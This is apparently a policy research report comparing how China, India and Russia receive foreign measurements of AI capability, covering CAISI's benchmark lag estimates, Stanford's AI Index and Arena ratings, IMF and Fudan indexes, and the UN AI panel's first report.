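Some later findings favoured Chinese developers. In 2025, CAISI calculated that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. A few months later, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI compared no other American models because it had excluded those that performed much worse or cost much more per unit of text. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, from another Chinese company, as probably the most capable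 open-weight model when it was released. By Calvert's argument, a sceptical Chinese reader should give these findings extra weight, since the Commerce Secretary had wanted to announce the opposite.

### How nine benchmarks became eight months

The V4 Pro report covers nine benchmarks in five subjects. These are the scores of V4 Pro and two American models:

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
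|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
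| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and came within a point of it on the fifth. It fell well behind on three other tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles; PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, which asks it to work out the rule behind a series of grid puzzles.

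To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who have answered different questions. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Because every task is placed on the same difficulty scale, CAISI can compare a new model with an old one even if they took partly different tests.

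CAISI then converts ability into points on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI calculated the lag in months by plotting these points against release dates. It fitted a straight line to each country's frontier models and found that the Chinese line ran roughly eight months behind the American one. V4 Pro was level on the chart with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

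The statistical error in V4 Pro's score, which CAISI puts at 28 points either way, matters less than the choice and weighting of the tests. If GPT-5 scored about 800 and Opus 4.6, released some six months later, scored 999, American models were gaining about 33 points a month, so 28 points amount to less than a month of progress.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

DeepSeek's own technical report gives a shorter lag. On benchmarks the company chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

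CAISI published several reasons for preferring its own result. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It also used unpublished tests, which a model is less likely to have learned in training.

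Committing to a method in advance rules out one kind of bias, but the method can still favour one side. CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. If the calculation used only the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would each get a fifth of the total weight, because each is the only test in its subject, and PortBench would get a tenth. These are the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed furthest, and together they would make up half the result. The true weights differ somewhat because the calculation also used older benchmarks. If all nine tests counted equally, those three would make up only a third of the result, and the lag would probably shrink.

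CAISI could reply that the three mathematics tests measure much the same thing and that all three models scored above 90% on them. Tests that easy cannot reveal a gap, which is a good reason to rely on harder ones, but a test's difficulty does not settle how much hacking or puzzle-solving should count in a national comparison. The formula also assumes that a single ability explains a model's performance in every subject. V4 Pro fits this assumption poorly, since it matched a two-month-old model in mathematics and was much further behind in hacking, and the eight-month figure is an average over those subjects.

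Some of the three decisive tests are easier for outsiders to check than others. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and DeepSeek has released V4 Pro's weights, so laboratories in other countries could rerun that test on V4 Pro. Their results might differ from CAISI's 32%, because CAISI ran only part of the test and estimated the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private body, holds the ARC-AGI-2 questions and has shown them to a few third parties. Only CAISI holds PortBench. In May it promised to publish a detailed description later, and the GLM-5.2 report describes it in only a short paragraph.

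Even on a public test, a foreign laboratory may be able to reproduce only the Chinese models' scores. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, but the public versions have these safeguards switched on. Only the companies can grant access to versions without them, and a Chinese institute is unlikely to receive it.

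Small choices in the set-up also change the scores. GLM-5.2 scored between 5 and 10% lower on the mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for them. CAISI also changed the set of tests, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. On the new set, GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag may have shortened between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, or it may only look shorter because the tests changed.

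### Who decides what CAISI publishes

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became CAISI's director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes the departure as a resignation. A letter signed by Representative Ro Khanna (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) calls it a resignation on one page and an ousting on the next. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

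The partial halt in CAISI's publications began in June, when officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which linked the pause to fears that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still appeared in July. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes a market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it after the date on the cover.

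In its Kimi K2 Thinking report, the centre found that the model repeated Chinese Communist Party positions about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports have no such measure. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre had stopped publishing these findings, given that the AI Action Plan calls for them.

These accounts allege that officials chose which results the public could see, a practice that began earlier, but none alleges that officials altered a score. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then stayed in the Commerce Department for months. The main danger for a foreign reader is therefore selective publication. A Chinese ministry cannot tell whether CAISI has tested other models and withheld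 the results, or whether those results would have made China look stronger.

CAISI's defenders in Congress have given Beijing little reason to think the centre is neutral. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He wanted more openness as a way to keep the American lead.

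### A joint test with Britain

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5.

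UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) labels these results preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the institutes could run only some of their tests. Kimi K3's place on their trend chart depends on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, while the other models' places depend on several benchmarks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 had given that model 21% on ExploitBench, three points less than the joint report, a difference that hardly matters beside a gap of 44 points.

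The former diplomat in Just Security recommends more joint tests because Beijing would find them harder to dismiss as American protectionism. A second institute can catch errors in the first one's work, and Britain has less commercial interest in the result than the United States does. The two institutes had also reached similar estimates of the gap before they worked together. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model four months older, and UK AISI had separately put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind.

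But British endorsement does little to make the results legitimate in Beijing. UK AISI informs Britain's allies, and no Chinese scientist helped choose the tests. The same article also proposes using test results as the evidence for barring American firms from hosting Chinese models, and recommends measures to weaken China's AI developers. A Chinese official reading it would see that even an accurate score could contribute to sanctions.

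### Stanford's 2.7% and what it measures

The AI Index takes its comparison from Arena, a public website where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena uses many thousands of these votes to calculate a rating for each model, with a method borrowed from chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

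This percentage has no useful meaning because the ratings have no natural zero. Only differences between ratings predict votes, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction. That would make the American lead 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 points would make it 8.4%. The same calculation on CAISI's scale would put Opus 4.6 about 25% ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is just as arbitrary.

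A rating gap does have a meaning as a rate of winning. On the standard chess scale, the expected share of votes for the American leader is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Users would therefore prefer the American model's answer in about 56% of direct comparisons, a real but modest lead over the Chinese model. The 15 highest-rated models spanned only about 46 points in early 2026, and this lead covers most of that range. Four American companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, each had a model rated above the best Chinese one.

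Stanford HAI lists several weaknesses in Arena. Voters may prefer a wrong answer for its length or style. Companies may be able to test several versions of a model and keep the best, and those with more data from the site can train their models to do well on it. The institute also assumes that companies report accurate benchmark results, although it notes that independent tests sometimes produce lower scores. CAISI found such a discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

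### Why both answers can be accurate

Arena and CAISI measure different things. Most people who vote on Arena ask questions that any leading model can answer reasonably well, and a voter who receives two good answers may choose almost at random. CAISI's decisive tests contain long or unfamiliar tasks with a definite solution. A model can write an email as pleasing as a rival's and still fail to complete a software project. Even within CAISI's results, the gap depends heavily on the task: V4 Pro is nearly level in mathematics but far behind in hacking.

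The two institutions also compared different models at different times. Stanford took its ratings in March, when Opus 4.6 led. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April and included GPT-5.5, which scored far above Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's best Arena rating in March was 1,424, and it was not the leading Chinese company there.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the units, since Stanford's "2.7%" suggests a near tie and CAISI's "eight months" suggests a large lead. The top American model on Arena had 1,405 points in February 2025, and the top American score rose by 98 points over about 13 months, or 7.5 a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead equals about five months. This conversion is rough because it uses only two dates, but five months and eight months could easily describe the same situation.

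American politicians have used a similar range. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in April that the American lead might be only three to six months, and Khanna's letter in August gave the same range. So a negotiator who wants a figure that both capitals could use would do better to ask how many months Chinese models lag on named tests than to choose between the two headlines.

### How Chinese media and scholars used the AI Index

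Xinhua, China's state news agency, began *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) with the categories in which China ranks first: AI publications, citations, patents and industrial robots. Further down, Xinhua reported that the United States produces more top models and higher-impact patents and spends more than any other country. It mentioned that the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing but omitted the 2.7% figure. A Chinese government website republished the story.

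The state-owned newspaper China Daily drew a stronger conclusion. *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) calls the findings a turning point that ends "a long-assumed US lead in AI". The article quotes the judgment that the gap has effectively closed, gives the 2.7% figure without explaining what it is a percentage of, and cites Bessent's estimate as confirmation. It also reports figures that favour the United States, including 50 major AI models to China's 30 and 23 times as much private investment. The investment figure helps the newspaper's argument because it makes China's progress look more impressive.

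Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai studied the AI Index more closely. *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), by the university's centre for global AI governance, calls the index one of the most comprehensive publications in the field. It repeats the 2.7% figure and correctly names Arena as the source. The scholars note, without objecting, that the index's steering committee includes people from American AI companies.

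They do question what the investment figures count. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the Chinese figure leaves out government guidance funds, through which the state invests in favoured industries. These funds spent about $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, an estimated $184 billion of it on AI. The scholars took these numbers from a footnote in Stanford's AI Index, and Stanford itself warns that private investment probably understates China's total. Even if the funds had spent all $184 billion in 2025 alone, China's total would have been about $196 billion, still well below the American private figure.

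Fudan's scholars therefore criticised an American source using its own data and caveats, as an American economist might. They also described a "measurement crisis" in which companies disclose less and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models. They suggested that China, the United States and Europe could agree to work on better tests, because regulators in all three places need to know how to assess a leading model and the subject is less sensitive than data transfers or competition between companies. This is evidence of what some Chinese academics would accept, but Fudan's centre does not speak for the government.

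### China's answer to the distillation charges

Chinese officials have responded differently to American claims about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Later that month China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

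In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation, according to People's Daily's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). Mao also admitted to not having read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

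The commerce ministry argued its case more fully. It called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, also report that it threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry mostly disputed whether distillation is wrong and whether Washington may judge it, and did not address what any particular company did.

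A news search for an official Chinese reply to CAISI's test results finds only these answers on distillation. The silence is weak evidence, because a spokesperson may have answered a question about CAISI at a briefing that no outlet reported, or a ministry may have stayed quiet to avoid drawing attention to an unwelcome score. Still, it suggests that Beijing has not campaigned publicly against CAISI's measurements.

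The Decoder connected the tests to the accusations by suggesting that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on hacking. Anthropic blocks its models from answering advanced hacking questions, so a Chinese developer who trained on their answers would have learned little about hacking. Other explanations are possible, including Moonshot's own choice of training data. But the example shows why a Chinese official might hesitate to accept even a test result that looks accurate.

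### Flattering results or trusted authors?

China's different responses could mean that its officials and media welcome findings that flatter the country, or that they trust universities more than government agencies. The responses to Stanford's flattering headline and the security agencies' damaging distillation charges fit both explanations. Responses to a flattering claim from the American government or an unflattering one from a university can help tell them apart.

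Bessent's estimate is a flattering claim from a senior American official, and China Daily quoted it approvingly. If distrust of the US government determined how the estimate was received, the newspaper should have ignored it or treated it with suspicion. Its approval supports the flattery explanation, though a politician's remark differs from a technical report. An editor could also reason, as Calvert would, that an American minister has little to gain from admitting a narrow lead.

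But Chinese coverage also included some of the AI Index's less welcome findings. Xinhua reported the American lead in top models and spending, and Fudan's scholars repeated the 23-fold difference in investment before qualifying it. Editors who wanted only flattery could have left these out. However, the findings appeared inside a story about China's success, where they did little harm and made the rest look balanced. An American university report that was unflattering throughout would be a much better test.

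China may also have replied sharply to the distillation charges for a simpler reason. A government has to deny an accusation of misconduct that may lead to sanctions, whoever makes it, but it can leave a benchmark score unanswered. China's ministries might have answered Stanford just as sharply if Stanford had accused six Chinese companies of theft. The distillation case may therefore be very weak evidence of how Beijing regards American measurements.

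CAISI's reports offer a way to separate these explanations, because they contain findings both favorable and unfavorable to China. If Chinese outlets welcome flattery from any source, they should have reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model, but passed over the eight-month lag. If they distrust the agency itself, they should have ignored or disputed all of these findings. A researcher could count the Chinese-language stories about each finding. A researcher could also check whether Chinese outlets gave less space to past editions of the AI Index that were less favorable to China. The 2025 edition still found the United States dominant, according to China Daily, and earlier editions showed a wider gap in models.

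An experiment could test the effect of authorship using the method of the Gorbachev study. Researchers could show Chinese officials or analysts the same estimate, such as a lag of eight months, and attribute it at random to Stanford, CAISI or a Chinese institute. A second version with a lag of two months would show how much the result matters. The experiment would still measure only what people say about a number, not what planners rely on in private.

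## How Russia, India and other governments use foreign AI rankings

India is another test of whether a government judges a measurement by its result or its source. In January 2026, an Indian minister could draw on a poor ranking from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a good one from Stanford. There is less evidence from Russia, because Russian officials and executives often compare their country's AI with others' but seldom say who measured it.

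### The exchange at Davos

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, opened a World Economic Forum panel on 20 January by describing the Fund's index of how ready countries are for AI. She sorted countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening. She named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the top three and mentioned India and Saudi Arabia among emerging economies "in the higher spectrum", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026). The moderator, Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group, then told Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, that India was "clearly in the second grouping".

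Vaishnaw replied that India was clearly in the first category. He said he did not know the IMF's criteria, but that Stanford ranked India third for AI penetration, preparedness and talent. He then said it ranked India second for talent. Georgieva later denied having put India in the second category and offered to accept his claim that it belonged in the first.

Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) attributed the "second category" remark to Georgieva, but Vaishnaw had rejected the moderator's paraphrase. The Indian government headlined its own account *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). The IMF's published ranking was much less favorable to India than the paraphrase. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, reported in 2024 that the IMF had placed India 72nd of 174, with a score of 0.49. Singapore led with 0.80,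 and China came 31st with 0.63.

### Third in one index and 72nd in another

The two rankings measure different things. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It combines official statistics and surveys from eight institutions, including the International Labour Organization and the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. The index mostly describes conditions for firms and workers across a whole country, and Georgieva said China cannot rank near the top because of its size. India scored just below Indonesia on digital infrastructure and well below China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India scores lower than some Asian peers in AI preparedness*.

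Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which the AI Index team produces, measures how much AI activity a country has. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that covers 36 countries and uses 42 indicators weighted by a panel of experts. Counting national totals, such as publications and patents, helps large countries in this kind of index. A country with a million AI engineers and poor rural broadband can therefore rank high in Stanford's index and low in the IMF's without either institution making a mistake.

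India ranked third in 2024 with a combined score of 21.59 points, according to Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool*. South Korea scored 17.24 and Britain 16.64. Vaishnaw's summary was loose because "preparedness" is the IMF's term and Stanford's headline ranking combines many other things.

The same newspaper reported that India had climbed from seventh place in 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) revised the indicators for the edition in which India climbed. AI Spectrum India, a trade website, says the revision cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into a single talent category, which suited India's strengths.

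India's climb does not seem to come from the revision. Stanford HAI originally ranked Britain third and South Korea seventh for 2023, but its newer figures put Britain sixth and India seventh for that year. Stanford must have recalculated 2023 with the new indicators, so India's earlier and later ranks are comparable. Britain's three-place drop between the two versions of the 2023 ranking shows how much a country's rank depends on the choice of indicators.

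### Does India prefer American figures?

The transcript confirms that a non-aligned government preferred an American university's figure to one from the IMF, an international body. But the contrast between the two sources is limited, because the IMF is based in Washington and the United States is its largest shareholder. An Indian official who distrusted American influence would have had reason to discount both.

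Indian officials also quote international bodies when the news is good. *India climbs to 36th in global frontier tech readiness*, published on the government business portal IndBiz, celebrates India's rise from 48th to 36th in an index by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. India ranked third in that index for research and development but 113th for skills, far below the high rank in AI talent that Vaishnaw claimed. Both can be true, since India can have very many AI specialists while most of its people have had little schooling.

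Unflattering rankings circulate inside the Indian government too. IndiaAI published India's 72nd-place ranking, and Guite (2024), an Indian Economic Service official, presented the IMF's index and a British one at an IMF statistics event. Civil servants may use a ranking that a minister would not quote. The minister's choice at Davos is evidence about what India says in public, where India's rank seems to have mattered more than who compiled the ranking.

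India's ambassador to Moscow, Vinay Kumar, used the Stanford ranking again a month later in an article for Russia's state news agency, which ran it under the headline *US, China, India among top three countries in AI competitiveness* (TASS, 13 February 2026). Kumar evidently expected an American university's name to carry weight with Russian readers. The headline gave the result but did not name Stanford.

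### Russian comparisons without sources

Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, develops one of Russia's leading AI models, and its executives openly say that Russia is behind. According to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026), chief executive German Gref said in September 2026 that Russian models trailed Chinese ones by about six months "by all estimates". He did not name the estimates. *AI Is Like a Nuclear Project*, a summary of a Reuters interview, reports that his deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, said in late 2025 that Russia trailed the United States and China by six to nine months.

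These figures are hard to reconcile with American ones. If Russian models were six months behind Chinese models, and Chinese models were eight months behind American ones, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Russia would trail the United States by about 14 months. That total is well above Vedyakhin's range, though it is crude because it combines Russian estimates whose basis is unknown with a CAISI estimate that depends on its choice of tests. Without a source for the Russian figures, nobody can tell whether Sber's executives disagree with CAISI or have not used its results.

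Gref's admission may have served Sber's interests, since he blamed the slow progress on limited computing power and Sber needs chips. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* (2026), report that Gref discussed buying Chinese chips during President Putin's visit to China in May. A manager at Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, likewise warned in September that unequal access to computing power would leave Russia behind, according to Business FM (2026). Maxim Oreshkin, the Kremlin official who spoke at Gref's event, played down the gap and argued that how people use a model matters more.

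Russians also disagree about how many countries have AI of their own. Putin said in May 2026 that Russia was one of only three able to build models for sensitive uses such as defence, while Vedyakhin had counted seven countries with home-grown AI. Undated slides from Russia's economy ministry put the United States and China in a leading group, followed by Russia, India, the EU countries, South Korea, Japan and others, which have their own systems and are "trying to catch up". The ministry lists Southeast Asia, Africa and South America as consumers with no AI of their own, a label that a Brazilian developer would have as much reason to dispute as a ranking in any Western index.

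Russian views of Western indexes are harder to document. Vedyakhin of Sber said in late 2024 that Russia could significantly improve its position in international rankings by 2030. At the time, the British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil. His remark suggests that Sber thinks a higher place in such rankings is worth pursuing. According to GZERO Media, when Putin attacked foreign "monopoly and domination" in AI in 2023, his complaint was about the technology, not how outsiders measure it.

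Russian institutions publish their own comparisons, but on narrower subjects. The AI Alliance (2025), an association of Russian companies, ranks 203 Russian universities by how well they train AI specialists, and released a new edition in July 2026. In September 2026 the newspaper Izvestia said a study by Moscow's HSE University confirmed Russian leadership in theoretical computer science (Bely, 2026). On the same day the television channel 5-tv (2026) reported that Russia was among the top three BRICS countries for the number of AI studies and presented this as proof that Russian science could survive sanctions. The comparison covered only BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, so it left out the United States, Britain and the EU.

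A short search found no case of a Russian official citing or disputing an American estimate of AI compute. The search could easily have missed one, so this does not show that the Russian government accepts the estimates or ignores them.

### Biased figures and missing figures

At Davos, Saudi Arabia's investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, made the same claim as Vaishnaw, telling Georgieva that his country was "in your first category". He cited no ranking, but pointed to an Arabic language model, investment in data centres beyond the region's own needs, and medical software that had cut diagnosis time for diabetic eye disease by 80%. One Gulf minister does not represent Brazil, the African Union or the Group of 77 developing countries, but his reply shows which achievements a government may want an index to count.

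Neither minister accused the IMF or Stanford of distorting data. Vaishnaw argued that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading American ones, could do 95% of the work India needs, and that returns come from using them widely. If so, an index that rewards the largest models measures something of little importance to India, even if it is accurate. Cash and colleagues would call such information credible but not salient. Vedyakhin makes a similar case to Sber's foreign customers. He concedes that a model trained on local content will be less clever than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's but promises that it will "align with your values". Both men were also promoting the kind of AI their own countries make.

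Complaints of bias and complaints of omission need different remedies. An outside audit can expose a producer that has miscounted a country's chips or chosen weights to favour its own side. But if a benchmark has no questions in Arabic or Hindi, or an index has no data on a country's firms, an audit may find no errors in the published numbers, and someone has to collect the missing data.

Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users change the weights in its ranking, so an Indian analyst can give more credit to talent and less to large models. But changing the weights cannot add an Arabic test or a missing country, and the tool covers only 36 countries, fewer than a fifth of the UN's members. The IMF's indicators cover 174 countries but are too broad to show much about any country's models or chips.

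### A Chinese index built on American data

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, whose scholars had studied Stanford's AI Index closely, published an alternative in July 2026. Its Global AI Governance Index, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, describes the Stanford index as weighted towards technical ability and hard power. The centre argues that rich countries naturally judge others by capability because they lead in it, while most of the world cares more about access and fair sharing.

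The index covers 40 economies and has four dimensions of equal weight. Capability includes computing power, algorithms and data. Responsibility covers openness and trustworthiness, inclusiveness covers access and aid to poorer countries, and sustainability covers the environment, the economy and society. Within each dimension, the centre divides the weight equally among categories and then among the indicators in each category. The capacity of a country's chip clusters thus counts for

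1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/48, or about 2.1% of the total,

while its renewable energy capacity counts for

1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36, or about 2.8%.

China leads the world in renewable capacity by a wide margin. The centre also takes the logarithm of cluster capacity before scoring it from 0 to 100, which is common for very uneven data and narrows the gaps at the top. If the weakest country had 1 unit of capacity, China 1,000 and the United States 5,000, China would score about 20 without the logarithm and 81 with it.

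The United States still comes first, with 77.5 points to China's 71.4. France follows with 57.6, then Canada, Britain, Germany and India, which scores 48.0. China leads in inclusiveness, with 75.1 points to 60.4 for the United States. Inclusiveness would have to make up about 47% of the total for China to overtake the United States, if the other three dimensions kept equal weights. The American lead is therefore fairly robust, and a Chinese institution had no obvious interest in reporting it. China's first place in inclusiveness deserves more caution, because the centre designed that dimension and says the whole framework closely matches China's proposals for governing AI.

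The centre disputes what an index should count, but it takes many of its numbers from the producers it wants to counterbalance. According to its own list of sources, 17 of the 37 indicators use data from Epoch AI, Stanford or the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It uses Epoch's data for the capacity of chip clusters, even though the Chinese entries in the public version are rounded. Even its figures on digital aid, where China ranks first for the amount of finance, come partly from AidData, a research lab at an American university.

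Some of the new indicators are weak for the opposite reason, that Western sources have too little data on China. The measure of aid without conditions comes from the OECD's committee of donors, which China does not belong to. The centre fills gaps with values from countries with similar data but does not list which entries it filled, so a foreign ministry cannot tell how much of China's aid score is measured and how much is inferred.

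Governments outside China would also notice the index's links to the Chinese government. Fudan's president said that the central and Shanghai governments had backed the centre's work, according to *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), a China Daily article that the centre republished. The index opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping and concludes by recommending China's approach as an example to developing countries. American readers could raise the same objections to the index that Chinese readers might raise to CAISI. Its 40 economies, like Stanford's 36, also exclude most developing countries.

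China Daily's account of the launch of Fudan's index mentions no foreign government that uses it, and no such use is documented elsewhere. The index is less than five months old, so this may change. But India has little reason to adopt it, since Fudan ranks India below Britain and Germany, while Stanford ranks India above both.

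## How American data entered a United Nations report

In July 2026 a panel of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations published its first report on AI. According to the report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's leading AI clusters and China has 15%. Both figures come from the survey by Pilz and colleagues. A Chinese or Russian official who would rather not quote an American research group can now quote the UN instead. How much that helps depends on what the panel did with the figures before publishing them.

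### Forty members and no government approval

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, an open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of the applicants after weighing expertise, geography, gender and nominations from governments. No more than two members share a nationality. Two are American, two are Chinese and one is Russian.

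Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) names the panel's Chinese members as Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms.

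The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity for three years and may not take instructions from any government. Its findings do not need UN approval. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The choice was contentious. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports that the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise to "encourage political buy-in", an advisory council that could amend the text by a two-thirds majority, but the Panel has no such council.

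In Cash and colleagues' terms, the rich countries put credibility first, while the developing countries put legitimacy first. As a result, no government has approved anything in the Panel's report, including the figure of 15% for China's share of compute. Under the IPCC's rules, Chinese delegates could have objected to a sentence containing that figure, and if they hadn't, that would have been some evidence that China accepted it.

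The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member is expected to endorse every point. So readers cannot tell whether Wang, Song or the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, doubted a particular number. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticise this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) because the Panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

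The Panel also worked quickly. It first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The founding resolution did not say how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure, so the members had to work out the rules while writing the report. By comparison, the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and much of that time goes into reviewing drafts.

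### Money and conflicts of interest

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, paid for the Panel's work or contributed in kind. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions, but they do not claim that the donors influenced the text. Fudan University, also commenting on the donors, notes that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve the developing world. It suggests that such funding could become a basis for cooperation, provided it does not simply impose the donors' agenda.

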